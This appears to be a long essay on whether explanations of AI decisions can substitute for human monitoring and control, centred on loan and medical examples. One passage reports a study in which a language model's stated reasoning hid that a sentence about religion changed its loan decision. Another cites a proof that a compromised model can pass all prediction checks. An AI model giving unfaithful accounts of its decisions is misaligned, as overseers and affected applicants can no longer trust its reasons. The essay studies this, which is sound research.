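# Can Explanations of AI Decisions Replace Human Monitoring and Control?

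## The two views and what they disagree about

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of research that aims to explain to people why an AI system produced a particular output. Demand for such explanations grew with deep neural networks. Engineers can inspect every calculation inside one of these networks, but the philosopher Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that this does not help much, because there are too many calculations to survey and no single one means anything to a reader. Banks, hospitals and public offices use such systems anyway. Some researchers hold that staff can control a system only if they can see how it decides. Others would check it by different means, mainly its track record. Two talks in Australia in 2017 set out these positions plainly.

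Peter Norvig, then research director at Google, said in a talk at the University of New South Wales in Sydney that explanations are good to have but not enough without other checks. According to Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*, he imagined that a lender, human or machine, had turned him down for a loan and told him he did not have enough collateral. That may be the real reason, or it may be that the lender "didn't like my skin colour", and the applicant cannot tell which from the explanation. Someone who looks at all the lender's decisions, over a wide variety of cases, is better placed to tell, because many decisions together can reveal a bias that no single decision shows.

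Norvig said psychologists have found that people often decide first and produce an explanation only when asked, so the explanation may not describe the decision process at all. He expected machine learning to work the same way, with one system trained to get the answer and another trained to explain it. The second system's explanation is usually called post-hoc, meaning that a separate method generates it after the first system has decided. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what produced the first system's output.

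In *The Machines Learn But We Don’t*, the statistician Roger Peng (2017) was unimpressed and asked why, if a second, more readable model can account for the outputs, nobody simply uses that model instead. He added that society has ways of holding people to account for their decisions but has not yet agreed on who answers for a machine's. His question about the readable model is a good one, but it assumes that the second model could make the decisions itself. Norvig's explaining system has the easier job of supplying a reason for an answer that already exists. Its reasons deserve suspicion because a system could supply them fluently without being able to predict a single loan decision.

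Aki Ohashi, director of business development at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), spoke the same year at a government technology summit in Canberra. According to Computerworld's *‘Explainable Artificial Intelligence’*, Ohashi described current AI as a black box that gives no reasons for its answers, which "you take or leave". If a system builds a stock portfolio that runs completely against the market, the person in charge cannot tell whether the system is very clever or mistaken. That person also cannot answer for the decision, since "that's what the system told me" is no defence. Ohashi wanted systems that could show the reasons for their answers, and mentioned PARC's attempt to restrict the parts of a neural network to concepts people recognise, such as colour, shape and texture. According to the summit programme, AIIA's *Navigating Digital Government*, explainable AI "may be part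 of the solution".

The two speakers disagree partly because they had different people in mind. Norvig was concerned with an applicant or auditor who wants to know whether a lender is fair, and an auditor can wait for a few thousand decisions to accumulate. Ohashi was concerned with a portfolio manager who must act on a single decision today. The manager could learn from a long record how often the system has been right, but not whether it is wrong about this portfolio.

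Recent papers defend both positions in stronger terms. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that "meaningful human control" requires people to understand how a system makes decisions and to have working means to correct it. They treat understanding as the precondition because people cannot intervene effectively without it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues instead that post-hoc explanations can impair human judgement, and prefers systematic verification and certification by experts in the field where the system will work.

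### Narrow systems and broadly capable people

The case for keeping people involved usually rests on a division of labour, and *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues, 2021) gives a full version of it. A narrow AI system is built for one kind of task, such as scoring loan applications or recognising faces. Within that task it can collect and weigh far more data than a person can, faster and more consistently. It does badly when the situation has little structure or something rare happens. People are slower and prone to bias, but they cope with a much wider range of circumstances, including ones nobody foresaw. So the machine should do the calculating, and people should supervise the deviations and keep enough skill to take over when the machine fails.

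The hope is for complementarity, where a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. For example, a loan officer may know that an applicant's income fell last year only because of parental leave, which the scoring system has no record of. If the fall in income produced the low score, the officer should probably overrule a refusal. If the score was low because of old unpaid debts, the leave is irrelevant and overruling would be a mistake. The officer cannot use this knowledge without some idea of what drove the score. Much of the appeal of explanations comes from cases like this.

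Korteling and colleagues would base trust mainly on tested performance, and do not themselves conclude that systems must explain each decision. They want people to have general knowledge of what these systems are good at, which errors they tend to make, and when to hand a decision over or keep it. A driver can have that sort of knowledge about brakes without an explanation of each stop. General knowledge of a system is easy to confuse with an explanation of one output, and a loan officer might need either or both.

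The division of labour between people and machines is itself open to doubt. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's institutions, lists it among the common flawed assumptions about oversight. Researchers call it the "MABA-MABA trap", after "Men Are Better At, Machines Are Better At". In practice, people may accept flawed outputs or hesitate to overrule them, and the combination can have the weaknesses of both. What counts as "narrow" has also become less clear since 2021, because general-purpose language models can now be used on the same loan files as a purpose-built scoring system.

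### Kinds of explanation

The computer scientist Tim Miller considers a decision explainable if someone can understand why it came out as it did and how different inputs would have changed it. Explanation methods try to meet this standard in quite different ways. For a refused loan, the main ones would produce the following explanations.

- Feature attribution gives each input a share of the responsibility for the output, for instance that low collateral counted heavily against the applicant and a steady job counted slightly in favour. One widely used method, LIME, alters the inputs and records how the output changes, as Information Age's *Explainable AI* describes.
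- A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision: with $10,000 more in collateral, the lender would have approved the loan.
- An example-based explanation shows similar past cases, such as three earlier applicants with the same income and debts, and what became of their loans.
- A model simple enough to read needs no separate explainer. If the lender uses a short table of points, the applicant or the officer can add up the score by hand. This is the option Peng had in mind.
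- A language model's stated reasoning is the text that the model produces on the way to its answer, often called a chain of thought. It looks like a record of the decision process, but it is one more output, and may omit something that affected the result.

Norvig later moved towards counterfactual explanations. In a clip from AI Podcast's *Peter Norvig*, he calls explanations "one tool" for establishing trust, alongside validation and testing. When a loan refusal is suspected to be based on religion or skin colour, he would like to ask the lender what would have happened if the facts had been different and what he would need to change, but he still wants someone to examine all the cases together.

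*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) has since found an almost literal counterpart to his example in the written reasoning of language models. The study tested seven models on decisions about hiring, loans and university admission. For each attribute they suspected of influencing the decisions, the researchers wrote two versions of the same application that differed in that attribute, and compared the answers. In one pair of loan applications, a single sentence about religious affiliation changed the decision of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. The model's written reasoning did not mention religion in either version. It presented the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Someone who read only one of the replies would have found a sensible financial argument. Across 2,500 synthetic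 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

### Checking one case, checking many, and stepping in

Reading an explanation checks one case, while output monitoring checks a system by the pattern of its decisions and their results over many cases. The experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues also checks many cases, but the researchers changed the inputs themselves instead of only reading a record. If a bank's files show that it refuses one religious group more often, the reason may be that the group had less collateral on average. Collateral cannot explain a difference in decisions between two applications that are identical except for one sentence.

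The result of a decision can be harder to observe than the decision itself. A lender eventually learns whether an approved borrower repays, but it never learns whether a refused applicant would have. Outcome feedback, which means telling the person the right answer after each case, is therefore missing for refusals, the decisions that Norvig's applicant complains about. Experimenters can supply this feedback in a laboratory, but a loan officer may work for years without it.

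Neither sort of checking changes anything unless somebody can act on it. Human oversight means that people watch a system in use and have control over it, which is the power to change, overrule or stop what it does. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) likewise includes in oversight both monitoring for failures or biased outcomes and intervening in the process. People can monitor a system without having the power to intervene. The EDPS paper notes that when the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter how the regulator applied it. Better explanations would not have given the group that power.

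Organisations can involve people in AI decisions to different degrees. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a common scheme in which a person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. If a loan officer approves every loan, someone looks at each applicant, but the officer may simply anchor on the score. An officer who watches for exceptions needs some way to tell a bad decision from an unusual one. Reviewing overall performance scales well but detects harm to individuals late. A lender might combine these approaches, using aggregate review for ordinary loans and individual approval above a certain sum. The explanation a person needs depends heavily on which of these roles they have.

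### Three questions that people run together

An explanation is faithful if it is true to the system. Researchers can often study faithfulness without involving users, by comparing the explanation with how the system behaves when they change its inputs or internal workings.

Only experiments with people, or records of people at work, can show whether an explanation helps a person catch errors. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following the advice when it is wrong. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's advice over other evidence. A faithful explanation can fail to help because it is too complicated to use. It may also, as the EDPS paper warns, make routine decisions clear without showing that the present case is one the system cannot handle. An unfaithful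 explanation could occasionally help, if it looked so odd that the officer rechecked the file.

The two views disagree about whether explanations are a substitute for other checks or a complement to them. If explanations are a substitute for monitoring, a lender that provides them can stop auditing its decisions without any loss of safety. If they are a complement, each catches something that the other misses, and the lender should keep both. Norvig showed that explanations are insufficient, but they may still be useful, as Ohashi hoped to show. Even if they are useful, the lender may still need audits.

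Few authors argue that either explanations or human oversight can fully replace the other. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Explainability* reports that most members of a 2025 panel of 30 experts rejected the idea that effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability, and many of them called the two complementary. The closest claim to substitution concerns discrimination. According to Buijsman, the philosopher Maya Krishnan holds that the distribution of a system's outcomes is enough to identify bias, with no explanation required. That covers Norvig's applicant fairly well, at least if someone keeps the records, but it does little for Ohashi's portfolio manager.

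There is also a mathematical result against relying on tests of predictions alone. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that a reliable model and a compromised one can be identical under every check on their predictions, yet differ without limit in the fidelity of their explanations and in how they behave once deployed. These checks include accuracy and calibration, which is whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The theorem covers only certification, so a lender that kept monitoring real decisions and repayments might still notice a problem with the compromised model, though only after it had begun to turn applicants away.

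## Philosophical arguments for and against requiring explanations

Liu and Xu's claim that people must understand a system in order to control it is the end point of an argument that its supporters rarely write out. In full it goes roughly like this:

1. A narrow AI system fails in some situations, especially ones outside the task its designers had in mind.
2. People can recognise these failures, because they know things about the situation that are not in the system's data.
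3. To recognise a failure, a person must know the grounds of the system's decision.
4. The power to change, overrule or stop a system is of little use to someone who cannot recognise its failures.
5. So useful control requires explanation.

The conclusion follows from steps 3 and 4 alone. Steps 1 and 2 explain why it would be worth putting a person in control.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the purpose of requiring explanations in AI ethics guidelines is to secure this kind of control. Someone who knows why an algorithm reached a decision can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it. Robbins rejects the requirement, but he specifies what would satisfy it. The explanation has to reach the person who uses the system. A heat map over a brain scan is no use to most patients, but their physician may be able to judge from it whether the diagnosis is sound.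 The explanation also has to name the considerations that counted for or against the decision. According to DeepMind, its Go program AlphaGo runs simulations and then picks the move it visited most often. A specialist can learn from this how AlphaGo chose a move, but not which considerations made the move a good one.

### How well the premises hold

Hardly anyone disputes that narrow AI systems fail. Buijsman mentions Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down in the middle of the highway. He adds that developers usually discover such mistakes only through extensive testing, because nobody understands the systems well enough to foresee them. Systems also fail on ordinary cases within their task. Robbins describes an algorithm that identifies malignant moles better than dermatologists do but performs poorly on dark skin.

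People recognise some failures much more easily than others. Any driver can see that the moon is not a traffic light, but weighing forty variables in a loan file is much harder. Korteling and colleagues want people to supervise narrow systems, but they put the capacity of human working memory at only 10 to 50 bits per second. They also note that psychologists have described more than 200 cognitive biases, which awareness courses seem unlikely to eliminate.

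Even someone who could recognise a failure may have stopped looking for one. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues call this the control problem. As a system becomes more reliable, the person supervising it grows complacent and is less likely to notice the mistakes that remain. Psychologists and engineers have known about this pattern for decades from studying autopilots and industrial plants. It is worst with a system that is right nearly all the time, which is reliable enough to make its supervisor complacent but still fails often enough to need an alert one. It affects experts as well as novices, and training does not help much. Supervisors' skills also fade, so a loan officer who has spent five years approving scores may no longer be much good at assessing a loan from scratch.

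The control problem is a difficulty for both views. It counts against the idea that having a person supervise an accurate system is enough to make it safe. It also counts against the hope that explanations will restore control, because a bored supervisor can ignore an explanation as easily as a score. An explanation might give her something to check, or it might lead her to pay less attention.

The most doubtful premise is that recognising a failure requires knowing the grounds for the decision. The driver who sees the moon needs no explanation to recognise the error. Comparing the algorithm's accuracy across groups of patients reveals that it is bad at judging moles on dark skin. Robbins points out that an explanation would not reveal this, because the algorithm does not treat skin colour as a consideration.

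However, people cannot detect some failures without knowing the grounds for a decision. A chess player might choose the best move only because it makes the board look more balanced. Robbins doubts that anyone would take this player's advice about the next move. Similarly, if an algorithm labels someone a dangerous criminal because of his race, a judge should reject the label even if it is correct. The premise is also plausible when a person must act on a single decision and cannot check it independently, as is often true of the loan officer. The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that control requires explanation for some decisions and some kinds of failure.

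### Trust without explanations

Those who reject the requirement usually object that it can make systems less accurate. The philosopher Alex London, in a 2019 paper that Buijsman discusses, points out that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. London argues that where knowledge of causes is missing, nobody should prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one, because the less accurate system will leave patients with more undiagnosed diseases and unnecessary tests.

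The comparison with drugs works well for choosing a system, since a hospital can test a diagnostic system in a trial much as it would a drug. It works less well for a single recommendation. A doctor in 1950 did not know how aspirin worked, but she knew she was giving it to her patient for a headache. A doctor who follows an opaque system may not know why her patient should get the treatment it recommends. London's choice between accuracy and explainability also arises only if explainable systems are less accurate, and Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off.

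Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn the same attitude into a theory called computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can say how the process works. Applied to AI, a physician has good reason to believe a system's results if the system yields trustworthy results most of the time. Formally, the next results from a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than they would be if an unreliable process had produced the earlier good results by luck. If a reliable system calculates chemotherapy doses, the staff are justified in trusting a dose even though none of them can follow the calculation.

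Somebody still has to establish that the system is reliable. Durán and Jongsma take four indicators from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Verification compares the system's answers with known solutions, and validation compares them with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis checks whether a result depends on the core of the model or is an artefact, for instance of a poor simplification.
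- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations shows how well the methods behind the system have worked before.
- Expert knowledge enters through the specialists who evaluate the system and its results.

A good test score is therefore not enough to show that a system is reliable. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical test, but experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality, so the system would still count as unreliable. Reliability can also differ between hospitals. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

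They also argue that explanations could not justify trust in an algorithm. Suppose a hospital uses a second program, P, to explain an opaque algorithm, A. P gives the physician an appealing heat map or decision tree, but it may be biased or leave out variables that matter. To be sure that P represents the workings of A, she would need an explanation of P, which would raise the same problem. This is a good objection to taking a post-hoc explanation on faith, but it does not apply to a table of points that a loan officer can add up by hand. The hospital can also test P by changing the inputs to A and checking whether the outputs change as P predicts. The physician would then trust P for the same reason that a reliabilist trusts A, because it has held up under testing.

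Durán and Jongsma seem undecided about whether transparency is required. They present computational reliabilism as a view that does not require it, but they later propose transparency as an additional indicator of reliability and call it necessary, though not sufficient. In *Response to our reviewers*, they report that their critics' most prominent worry was about the merits of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

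Durán and Jongsma do not think that a justified belief settles what to do. Suppose that a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. To keep the baby safe, some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups believe the algorithm and have clinical data supporting their choice. Durán and Jongsma therefore want physicians and patients to deliberate about the results of even a reliable system. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, also discuss this gap between justified belief and justified action. They find some of the argument compelling but still see reasons for fear.

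Robbins uses an example to show why reliability isn't enough to justify a particular decision. The best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient, and a nurse asks why. Saying that the decision was good because the best surgeon made it would not answer the question. The surgeon's record is a reason to expect that she acted well, but the nurse is asking about a case that looks like an exception. Ohashi's portfolio manager is in much the same position.

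Maya Krishnan takes a more sceptical line. The abstract of her paper, *Against Interpretability* (2020), announces a challenge to the widespread agreement that machine learning has a "black box problem" at all, partly because words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. According to Buijsman, she then considers three problems that explanations are meant to solve, and thinks that each has another solution:

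- The justification problem is that a decision-maker needs a justified belief in the output. Krishnan's answer is reliabilist: a sufficiently reliable system is enough.
- The discrimination problem is that bias may go unnoticed. Besides the distribution of outcomes, which can reveal bias, she points to methods for reducing it that work on opaque models.
- The reconciliation problem is how to combine a person's judgement with the system's when they differ. She suggests that the person only needs to know which features the system considered.

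Her answer to the reconciliation problem only partly helps the loan officer. In the parental-leave case, the officer could see from a list of features that the system has no record of the leave, but not whether the fall in income produced the low score. Buijsman doubts the answer for another reason. In experiments, even giving people scores for how much each feature mattered did little to improve their decisions.

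Korteling and colleagues base trust on two kinds of testing, which they call verification (checking that a system meets its specifications) and validation (checking that it meets its users' goals). People trust aeroplanes and mobile phones on this basis, with almost no idea how they work. They argue that objective performance is a better foundation for trust than an explanation that appeals to the user, and that demanding explanations might limit AI to what people can understand. But validation can only cover conditions that somebody thought to test. It is a good reason to trust a system in ordinary conditions, but it helps a supervisor much less when something unexpected happens.

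### Robbins's catch-22

Robbins accepts that some decisions need explaining, but he argues that the usual principle wrongly attaches this requirement to AI instead of to the decision. He expects a reason if his daughter hits her brother but doesn't need one if she suddenly starts to dance, and nobody infers from the first case that children must be explicable in general. Likewise, a loan refusal calls for reasons whether a person or a machine makes it, but many opaque systems never make decisions of that kind. For example, when a bank's fraud detector locks a card until the customer confirms a purchase, people care only about how often the detector is right.

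A more contentious example is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected arrests 30 seconds faster on average than human operators, with an accuracy of 93% against their 73%. Robbins says that the program cannot cause harm, because if it misses an arrest the caller is no worse off than without it. In a footnote he reports a colleague's concern that operators might come to believe there is no heart attack unless the program reports one. Callers could then be worse off, so even this case is not free of the control problem.

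For decisions that do need reasons, Robbins poses a dilemma that he names after Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*. A lender might spend millions on making its scoring system explainable. A loan officer then overturns a refusal because the explanation is that the applicant is short and lives in a mostly dark-skinned neighbourhood. She accepts an approval because the explanation is a low ratio of debt to savings and a high ratio of income to rent. In both cases she must already know which considerations are acceptable. If she does, the lender could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. If she does not, she cannot use the explanation to check the decision.

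The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because someone can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how to combine them. The officer may be certain that income, debts and missed payments are fair grounds, but not know how much a missed payment should count against someone whose income is rising. A learning system may find weights that predict repayment better than any rule she could write, and she can still reject a score that depends on the applicant's height. People can also recognise a bad reason without having listed it beforehand.

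Robbins gives a partial answer: a system may discover a consideration nobody had thought of, such as a link between a certain eye colour and a disease, but he thinks doctors should then test the link and, if it is real, program it in the ordinary way. This is sensible for one link but hardly practical for thousands of small interactions between variables. His dilemma does challenge lenders whose decisions are simple enough for a written rule, since he, like Peng, would ask why they are not using one.

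### Whether people explain themselves any better

London, Durán and Jongsma, and Korteling and colleagues all make a version of the argument that people cannot properly explain their own decisions either, so it seems unfair to expect machines to explain theirs. The classic psychological source for this parity argument is *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, and that the reasons people report are often plausible guesses.

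Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, describes an experiment in which Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to present the face they had rejected and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made. Zerilli and colleagues, among others, conclude that human decisions are no more transparent than algorithmic ones. On this view, if people accept after-the-fact reasons from each other, they should accept them from a machine. Korteling and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson and wonder whether a black box that gives no explanations might deserve more trust than one that invents them.

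Peters accepts the experiments but thinks the parity argument overlooks that a person who gives a reason also commits herself to acting on it. If a recruiter says that she turned down a candidate for lack of experience, and the next day hires someone equally inexperienced, her colleagues will object. She therefore has an incentive to make her later decisions match what she said. Even if her stated reason was wrong about the first decision, it may become a good guide to later ones. Some evidence supports this. In follow-up studies, people who had defended the switched face kept choosing it when they saw the pair again. In another experiment, people received false feedback about their answers to a political question, and many adopted the attitude they had supposedly expressed. The change was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

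A separate explaining program has no such influence on the system it explains. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity. Because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the explaining program reports that the prediction was based on age. It will keep making this error until a programmer notices, whereas a judge who cited age would be under some pressure to base later decisions on age.

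The reply is more convincing about future decisions than about the one being explained. If the judge cited age but was reacting to ethnicity, she has wronged this defendant, and her later consistency does not undo that wrong. Peters concedes that people do not always act in line with the reasons they give. He also knows of no study that compares how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

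His account assumes that one program decides and another explains. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers is a less clear case. The text can influence the answer, so the model might in principle keep to its stated reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 did not keep to them in the paired loan applications from Arcuschin and colleagues, where it weighed the same debt-to-income ratio in opposite ways. A loan officer's coworkers would demand an explanation if they saw this, but each of the model's two replies went to a different reader, who had no other reply to compare it with.

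Peters also warns designers that people are used to reasons that bind whoever gives them, and may extend the same trust to a machine that offers reasons in the same form. Telling them that the machine's reasons don't bind it would correct this, but it might also put them off highly accurate systems.

### Accurate systems and poor decisions

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medical systems is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a system generalises or that clinicians and machines make good decisions together. Buijsman builds a wider argument on the need for good joint decisions. He accepts, for the sake of argument, the critics' standard that only outcomes matter. But the outcomes that matter to a bank's customers are the decisions officers make after seeing the system's advice, and these can be worse than the advice.

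Suppose the system is right about 90 of 100 applications. The officer overrules 15 of the right answers and corrects 5 of the 10 wrong ones, which leaves 80 right decisions. She improves on the system only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. Buijsman cites experiments in which people did badly, in some because they ignored good advice and in others because they followed poor advice.

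Explanations would not necessarily help. Buijsman admits that in most experiments the usual kinds made little or no difference. He notes that participants also became no better at predicting what the system would do, and infers that the explanations had not given them any real understanding. This inference is reasonable, but it makes his position hard to test, because he can say that any explanation that fails to help was not good enough to count. He also has some positive evidence from a few studies in which explanations that made an answer easier to check reduced overreliance. He concedes that if an opaque system led to better decisions despite these difficulties, outcomes alone would give no reason to reject it.

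Buijsman's other argument from outcomes concerns mistakes found after the decision. A refused loan applicant who suspects an error in her file needs to know what data the lender used, which the lender can tell her without explaining its decision. But if she accepts the data and thinks the lender drew the wrong conclusion from it, she needs to know its reasoning. Henin and Le Métayer propose that she could instead put forward a different rule for such decisions and test it against the system's. Buijsman replies that nobody knows exactly where an opaque system divides approvals from refusals, so it is hard to say how the new rule differs or why it is better, except that it gives the applicant what she wants.

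Developers who want to prevent a mistake from recurring have a similar difficulty. The moon is round and has roughly the colour of an orange light, so the cause of that error was easy to guess. Subtler errors are harder to diagnose from outputs alone. Buijsman concedes that expecting explanations to allow targeted repairs may be wishful thinking, since developers can do little with most systems except retrain them on different data. He sees some promise in research, for instance at Anthropic, that isolates the parts of a neural network behind a particular behaviour, although changing those parts can have unintended effects.

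People can still be responsible for how they use an AI system they cannot explain. Durán and Jongsma point out that physicians already answer for their use of MRI scanners, which most of them could not fully explain. They are probably right about blame, but a physician can be held responsible for a wrong diagnosis without anyone finding out what went wrong inside the system, and the same mistake may then happen to the next patient.

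### What the people affected can demand

Other arguments, which Buijsman calls procedural, would apply even if explanations never improved a decision. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know the rules to pursue their goals under them, and they need to know what happened in order to remedy a mistake or an injustice. A loan applicant who knows that the lender compares debts with income can pay off a credit card before she applies. If the lender refuses her anyway and explains why, she can point out that one of the debts it counted is not hers. Vaassen similarly argues that opaque decisions leave people less able to shape their lives according to their own goals. In medicine, Chan holds that respect for a patient's dignity and autonomy requires being able to explain the diagnosis or the recommended treatment.

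Seth Lazar's argument concerns political power. AI systems intensify existing power relations and introduce new ones, and he argues that power must meet standards of legitimacy and proper authority to be compatible with individual liberty, equality and collective self-determination. A benefits office that made the best possible decisions with a system nobody could explain would still be exercising power over claimants who could not hold it to account.

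Durán and Jongsma answer the medical version of this argument. When a system names a single treatment and the patient has no say, they blame the lack of choice rather than the system's opacity. A system could instead rank several suitable treatments, and the physician could discuss the risks and side effects of each with the patient. The physician would have to explain the treatments but not the algorithm. This seems right for treatment, but it does not carry over easily to loans or benefits, where the lender or agency controls all the options and the applicant wants to know why she was refused.

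Another answer is to be open about the system as a whole. Loi and colleagues, and Buijsman in earlier work, have proposed that organisations publish what a system is for, what it optimises, how well it performs and what biases it has. People can then protest against a system that works against their interests. The information would be of limited use to an applicant who has no objection to the system in general but thinks it got her case wrong.

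The procedural arguments require a different kind of explanation from the one needed for control. Robbins directs explanations to the person using the system, because a loan officer who learns that an applicant's debt-to-income ratio counted against her can tell whether it was bad enough to justify a refusal, while the applicant usually cannot. The applicant may get more from a counterfactual that tells her what to change. A bank could give its officers everything they need to overrule the system without giving its customers a useful explanation, or do the opposite.

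### Explaining the decision with an opaque aid

Buijsman thinks that all these demands are legitimate and that current methods cannot meet them, since nobody can yet properly explain the most complex systems. Taken strictly, the demands would rule such systems out of high-stakes work. He avoids that conclusion by arguing, much as Robbins does, that only the final decision must be explainable. Robbins infers that machine learning should not make decisions that need reasons. Buijsman adds that it can still contribute to them, provided that a person can give the full reasons without mentioning the system, and he gives three examples.

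- In one system for suspected sepsis, the AI does not predict whether the patient has the infection. It suggests hypotheses to consider and further tests that would reduce the uncertainty. The clinician then explains the diagnosis by the results of tests that she understands.
- In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system read the images independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either of them flagged a possible cancer, the patient went on to further tests. The arrangement saved a good deal of work and detected more cancers.
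- An insurer described by Zerilli and colleagues pays a claim automatically if the system gives it a high enough score. All other claims go to an employee, who assesses them without help from the AI and can give reasons for every rejection.

None of these arrangements requires a person to watch for errors in the system's answers, the role in which people grow complacent. In the insurer's case, the opaque system makes only favourable decisions, and few people contest those. But the person's work is not always fully separate from the machine's. A clinician who runs the tests the AI suggests may never think of the test it left out, and Buijsman acknowledges that he assumes clinicians will remain skilled at choosing tests themselves.

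The insurer's employees are also less independent than they seem. The company presents the remaining claims to them as complicated cases that need human attention, but an employee who knows how the scheme works also knows that the system did not approve the claim on her desk. A lender that copied the scheme would have the same problem. It could approve high-scoring applicants automatically and let officers decide the rest without seeing a score, so that every refused applicant could ask a person for reasons. But automatic approval can also harm borrowers who are unable to repay the loan.

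## Whether explanations are true to the system, and what output records show

Durán and Jongsma's physician could not tell by looking whether the explaining program, P, described algorithm A correctly. Researchers usually test this by changing the system, or the case it is given, and checking whether the explanation changes to match. They have tested attribution methods, which use a separate program like P, and the reasoning that language models write out themselves.

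### How LIME builds an explanation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* The method needs no access to the inside of a system, only the ability to run it. For one refused loan application, it works roughly like this:

1. Describe the application by features that a person can recognise, each either present or absent, such as low collateral or a short time in the current job. For a text the features are words, and for an image they are patches of similar pixels.
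2. Make a large number of altered copies, each with a random selection of the features removed. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in one example.
3. Run the lender's system on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight, so that copies closer to the original count for more.
5. Fit a simple model that adds up a coefficient for each feature, and keep only a handful of features. The coefficients are the explanation.

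For each copy z, f(z) is the output of the lender's system, g(z) is the simple model's output, and π(z) is the copy's weight. LIME sets the simple model's coefficients to minimize the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies. The simple model should therefore match the lender's system for applications like this one, but it may be badly wrong about others.

The coefficients can mislead even when every step works as intended. Suppose one lender refuses applicants who have both low collateral and a short time in their job, while another refuses applicants who have either. Both lenders refuse an applicant with both problems. With two features, LIME can create only four different copies of her application. If all four have equal weight and a refusal is coded as 1, LIME gives each feature a coefficient of 0.5 at both lenders. But she could get the loan from the first lender by fixing either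 problem, while she would have to fix both to get it from the second.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a simple additive model may not be faithful where a system is highly non-linear. They suggest measuring how well the model fits the copies and showing users the result. That would help here, because the simple model predicts 0.75 for the applicant at the first lender and 1.25 at the second, when the right answer is 1 at both. The choice of features can also make an explanation unfaithful. If a system labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", for example, no single patch of the image accounts for the label. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to the randomness of the copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

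Some critics think that no method of this kind could be fully faithful. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues that this is true by definition, because if the simple model matched the system completely, the system would not be a black box. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, adds that people can absorb only a limited amount of information, so explanations have to leave out more as systems grow. But an explanation can leave things out without being wrong. The loan officer in the parental-leave case only needs it to be right about whether the fall in income lowered the score. She could check this by rerunning the application with the previous year's income.

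### Tests of attribution methods

The best-known early tests were of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered for a system's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change if someone erases the learning. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer after another, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks to memorise images with shuffled labels, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7. These networks did no better than chance on new images, so their maps should look quite different from those of a properly trained network.

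Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps from a network with random weights as from a trained one. Plain gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output, passed the tests, as did GradCAM. Integrated gradients were harder to judge, because the map still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised much of the network, but no longer showed correctly which pixels counted for the answer and which against it. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced pictures that looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. A physician could easily find such a map convincing, because it would trace the anatomy in the scan.

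*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that these results depend on the task and the data. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed the checks. So a method that fails on one set of images may pass on another. Passing is also weak evidence for a method, since it shows only that the map depends on the network in some way.

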